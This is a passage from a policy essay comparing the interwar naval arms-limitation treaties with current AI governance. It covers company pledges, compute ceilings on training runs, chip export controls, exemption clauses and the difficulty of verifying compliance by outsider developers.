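Others cite the naval treaties as a warning. *AI Dialogue with China*, a paper from the American think tank R Street Institute evidently written just before the Trump–Xi summit of May 2026, argues that Japan's departure left the other signatories with navies designed around limits that their adversary no longer recognised. The paper recommends talking to China about AI but signing nothing. Britain's new battleships support its argument, since their 14-inch guns kept to a limit that Japan never accepted. But the paper leaves out the two years' notice that Japan had to give, which the other signatories used to write an escalator clause into the next treaty.

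The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), another American think tank, prefers a comparison with Germany under the Treaty of Versailles. It expects China to cheat and says China wants limits because it is behind. Germany gave false tonnages for its ships in the 1930s, so the first point is hard to dismiss. The second fits the naval record badly, because the United States proposed the limits of 1922 even though it could have outbuilt everyone, and Japan was behind when it refused those of 1936.

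People have drawn contradictory lessons from the Washington Conference for a century. The historian Ernest May traces them in his foreword to *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (Goldstein and Maurer, 1994). Commentators praised its boldness in the 1920s and called it wishful thinking in the 1930s, and early in the Cold War sceptics cited it as a reason for strict enforcement. Almost all of them focused on the five signatories, although the navies outside the treaty are closer to the position of a country or company that did not help to write an AI rule.

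### Who is in and who is out?

Four arrangements show how differently outsiders can stand in relation to AI rules.

| Arrangement | Members | Notable outsiders | How an outsider can join |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul company commitments, May 2024 | Sixteen companies at first, including one from China | Most Chinese developers | By making the same public pledge |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models, July 2025 | Most large Western developers | Meta, which refused to sign that year | By signing, though EU law applies either way |
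| White House accord, September 2026 | Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia | Microsoft, Amazon and all foreign developers | No reported procedure |
| US–China dialogue, announced September 2026 | Two governments | Every other government | No reported procedure |

At Seoul, each company promised to publish the level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release any model whose risk it could not keep below that level. Each company set its own threshold, so a newcomer did not have to accept anyone else's.

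The EU code gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. A company that declines to sign must still obey the law if it offers a model in Europe, and must show its compliance another way. The naval schemes had no equivalent law behind them, so the League could not tell Spain that a tonnage limit applied whether or not it signed.

President Trump and six executives signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes it at length. Each company must monitor its models for dangerous abilities and for unauthorised access to computer systems. An internal team must check that the monitoring works, an outside auditor must assess it independently, and a committee of the company's board receives the reports. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common auditor or testing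 method.

Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* names several White House guests who did not sign the accord, including Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos. The list of signers had not grown two months later. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials met the same six companies on 3 December, with SpaceX attending in place of xAI. The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027.

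However, the White House (2024) announced in July 2024 that Apple had joined an earlier set of American pledges, the voluntary commitments that fifteen companies made to the Biden administration in 2023. Apple could sign the existing text, much as a navy could have accepted a 35,000-ton ceiling without negotiating a quota.

The US–China dialogue is younger and looser. In September, Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it would meet by November. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general.) On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing models before release and had agreed to alert each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

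Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent's statement afterwards that the two had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. China's official news agency reported only that Xi had called for cooperation against security risks and for AI to remain under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The Chinese wording does not mention military decisions. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI on the same day.

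None of the four arrangements sets a common limit on what a developer may build. They are closer to the 1930 promise by Greece and Turkey to give each other six months' notice, but weaker in one respect. Each country had to reveal its naval plans to the other, whereas under the White House accord the auditors report to a company's own board.

### Freezing latecomers where they stand

The status quo rule, which the officers at Rome soon abandoned, would have held each outside navy to the tonnage it already had. A modern version might limit each outsider to the AI chips it already owns, or to the computing power it used to train its largest model.

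Choosing the date would be even harder than it was in 1924. A battleship took about four years to build. Finke cites a large AI data centre built in about four months and a planned one-gigawatt centre, with a power demand roughly equal to a nuclear reactor's output, that should take twelve. If governments spent a year negotiating a freeze, an outsider could greatly strengthen its position before signing, and the prospect of a freeze would give it a reason to build quickly.

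The total would also be hard to define. If a Chinese company rents chips in a Malaysian data centre, a freeze could count them as Chinese, because a Chinese company uses them, or as Malaysian, because they are in Malaysia. Warships did not raise this problem, because it was clear which navy owned them wherever they sailed.

Even if the count were perfect, an outsider that accepted a freeze would be agreeing to stay behind permanently. Spain faced this problem at Rome, although the Washington powers had already capped their own fleets. The members of the White House accord can still train models as large as they like, so a freeze on everyone else would let the gap keep growing. It is hard to see what would persuade India or Brazil to accept that.

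### A ceiling on each training run

A limit on the computing power used to train any one model is a qualitative limit, like the limit on a battleship's displacement, so it avoids disputes over each country's share.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose such a limit as part of a wider treaty led by the United States and China. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that believes AI much more capable than humans could cause human extinction. They measure training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps a computer performs. Their treaty would ban any new training run above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a trillion trillion operations. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would need approval and monitoring,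 and smaller ones would need neither.

R Street objects that AI has no equivalent of tonnage, because the size of a model does not reliably indicate what it can do. The same was partly true of ships, as Germany's pocket battleships had shown, but the problem is much worse in AI. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year, as developers find better methods. To hold ability constant, a ceiling of 10<sup>24</sup> would have to fall quickly:

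| Years after signing | Ceiling that would allow the same ability (FLOP) | Ability of a run at the original 10<sup>24</sup> ceiling, in year-0 computation (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10<sup>24</sup> | 10<sup>24</sup> |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 2.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 8.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> |

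Soon after the fourth year, a developer could reach the originally forbidden level of ability with a run too small to need approval. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is estimated to have cut the computation needed about sevenfold on its own.

Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research into better methods as well, and check compliance by interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers. An outsider would have to accept far more than a ceiling. The naval treaties never restricted research into better ships, and the political scientist Hedley Bull, whom May cites, thought limits on big-gun ships had pushed work towards aircraft carriers and submarines.

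Latecomers would also complain that the proposed AI ceiling is below the computation that leading developers have already used to train models. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model of early 2025, used about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, four times the limit. The treaty would preserve access to existing models but prevent a newcomer from training its own equivalent, at least until methods improved, so the common ceiling would work partly like a freeze. The Washington ceiling of 35,000 tons, by contrast, did not constrain the outside navies at first because it was well above the size of any ship they owned.

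A higher ceiling would avoid this but restrain less. EU law lets developers exceed 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP but gives them extra safety duties if they do, which is probably easier for an outsider to accept than a ban.

### Exemptions for an absent rival

The Soviet Union's Far East reservation freed its Pacific fleet from the 1937 limits if Japan exceeded them first. An AI agreement might similarly release its members if a developer outside it trained a larger model than the rules allowed.

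The United States may not sign any agreement without a clause of this kind. In May 2026 Trump cancelled the signing of an order on AI because he disliked its text. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to get in the way of that (Fortune, 2026). The version he later signed set up only a voluntary review of new models.

Finke's withdrawal clause is the closest thing to a worked-out AI exemption. He imagines an outsider that has acquired enough chips to train at the treaty's limit and is starting to build a data centre for them. The clause requires four months' notice, based on the fastest construction time he found, so that a signatory could leave in time to stay ahead of the outsider. The naval treaty of 1936 also happened to require four months' notice, but a battleship begun at the end of the notice period was still years from service.

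The Soviet exemption had a geographic limit, which an exemption for software could not have. The Soviet Union could build oversized ships in response to Japan but had to keep them in the Pacific, which gave Germany some protection in the Baltic. If the United States trained a larger model in response to China, it could use that model against anyone and copy it to any data centre in the world, so every other member would have reason to claim the exemption too.

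Governments might also act on a false alarm. In 1938 the United States, Britain and France raised the battleship ceiling without proof that Japan had exceeded it. They were right about Japan, but a suspected secret training run would be harder to confirm or rule out. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders might have to weigh the risk of a hidden project against the risk of ending the agreement and joining a race.

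### Waiting for the other signature

Germany would not sign in 1937 unless the Soviet Union did, and Britain delayed its own ratification until Germany had agreed. Making American and Chinese commitments on AI depend on each other in the same way would answer the most common objection to restraint, that the other side would overtake whichever country held back.

An agreement between the United States and China would cover much of the AI field and buy time to recruit other countries. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped while everyone else continued, the next competitor might need a couple of years to catch up.

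Linking signatures gives the last country to sign a lot of leverage. Moscow used it to obtain seven cruisers and the Far East reservation. The links also helped delay the London Treaty by almost seven months, which mattered little because battleships took years to build. Finke puts the entire American lead over China in AI at about seven months. If both countries kept training models during an equally long wait for ratification, they could exceed the proposed limits before those limits took effect.

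Competing companies that link their promises face a legal risk that governments do not. The signatories of the White House accord agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The law firm Crowell & Moring warns in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) that this could raise antitrust concerns, and notes that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development. A promise to stop only if one's competitors stop looks like the agreements that antitrust law exists to prevent. Unless Congress creates an exception, companies may find it safer to make separate promises.

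### Chip export controls

The Washington Treaty barred its members from building oversized ships for outsiders or handing them old ones, and neither ban needed the outsiders' consent. Controls on AI chip exports work the same way, because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips and only a few companies can make them.

The United States tightened its controls on chip exports on 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi. According to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, the new rule aims to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. Exporters need a licence to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, although companies headquartered in the United States are exempt. The naval treaties never had to address remote use, because a country could not operate a battleship remotely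 while it was in another country's harbour.

The naval rule was also more even-handed. British yards could not build a 40,000-ton battleship for Chile or for the Royal Navy, whereas the chip controls restrict China without limiting what American companies may train. China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures. China had a ready way to retaliate, because its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire later that month, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

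The main difficulty with using supply limits to bring in outsiders is that, although they can keep a competitor weaker, they antagonise the country whose signature matters most and encourage it to make its own chips. The naval rules mostly affected countries that could not build large warships at home, and they did nothing to stop Japan.

Chips could instead be a reward for joining, which the Rome scheme lacked. Scher and colleagues would aim export controls mainly at states outside their treaty, and suggest offering members security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. This would give a country such as Indonesia a practical reason to sign. It would also send more chips abroad, so it could work only if inspectors could check how members used them.

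The United States has not taken this approach with China. In November Trump suggested that it might sell China Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, when they would no longer be the most advanced. The sale would depend on the chips' age, not on any promise from China.

### Companies, copies and a short lead

Governments signed the naval treaties and private shipyards had to obey them, whereas many AI commitments come directly from companies. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that the leading laboratories can now alter global security faster than governments can write rules. The laboratories' executives can also change a voluntary policy without the years of notice that a treaty might require.

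But a government can compel a company more easily than it can compel another state. If Microsoft stays out of the White House accord, Congress can still impose the same duties on it by law. Crowell & Moring report that Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which includes many of the accord's principles, and that several states have passed their own laws. So the outsider problem may be temporary for companies within one country. It is much harder to solve for a developer in a country that doesn't want such rules.

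A more serious difference from the naval cases is that software is easy to copy. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify the model. The Washington Treaty barred the powers from transferring warships, even as gifts. Publishing a model's weights makes them available to every outsider at once, and nobody can take them back. As reported, none of the accord's four layers of control restricts such publication.

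The best AI models with published weights trail the best models overall by months rather than years, so a rule that affects only the leading companies might not delay the spread of a dangerous ability for long. The navies outside the treaties were never that close behind the leading ones. Spain, for example, never acquired a ship equal to Britain's *Nelson*.

Outsiders can learn from the leaders' published methods and train on the answers of the leaders' models. If the leaders stopped, outsiders might therefore advance more slowly, and the lag might grow. But they would probably still reach the level at which the leaders had stopped, so a limit would need to bring them in before then.

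### What can a developer hide?

Battleships suited arms control because they were "easy to define and hard to hide", according to an article on nuclear and conventional weapons on the defence website 19FortyFive. Germany and Japan could not hide for long that they were building battleships, but Germany hid about 6,000 tons of the *Bismarck*'s displacement, and Japan hid the size of the *Yamato* altogether.

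An AI developer could hide the existence of a whole model more easily than a navy could hide a warship. A hull is visible on a slipway, whereas the same chips can train a new model or run an old one for customers. The largest training runs are harder to hide because they need many chips and a great deal of electricity. Scher and colleagues would look for them through supply records, power use, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers. R Street's claim that nobody could distinguish a research programme that obeyed a treaty from one that broke it is therefore too strong for these runs.

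Small installations are the harder case. The proposed treaty would require monitoring for any group of more than sixteen Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, or the equivalent. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025. At realistic speeds, they would take roughly two to five years to perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations, so hiding them would not matter much at first. But after four years of improvement at the estimated rate, the same sixteen chips could produce an equally capable model in one to three weeks.

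A developer would find it harder to hide the quality of a released model than a navy would to hide the quality of a ship. Outsiders could not simply ask to test the *Bismarck*'s armour or measure her true displacement. British engineers measured the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* only because she needed repairs at Gibraltar. Anyone who pays for access to a commercial model can start testing it the same day, and if the weights are published, they can examine the model itself. Outsiders can do neither with a model that the developer keeps for its own use.

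Britain knew roughly how many large ships Germany was building but not their true size, whereas outsiders can learn a good deal about the AI models on sale without knowing how many others exist. A declaration modelled on the naval treaties would therefore need to list every large training run, including those for models the developer does not intend to release.

Checking such a list would require access that developers have reason to refuse. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) notes that, in monitoring generally, the openness needed to prove compliance can also expose weaknesses to a rival. A navy that revealed a ship's displacement gave away one useful fact, but an inspector inside an AI laboratory might see the methods that keep the laboratory ahead, or get close enough to steal the model. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty could leak sensitive information and hope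 that devices built into the chips will eventually reduce the need for inspectors.

The interwar naval agreements relied on declarations without inspectors, and recent practice offers little encouragement for stricter verification. Uppsala University (2026) counts seventeen new arms agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. One of those two, New START, limited American and Russian nuclear weapons and expired in February 2026 without a successor.
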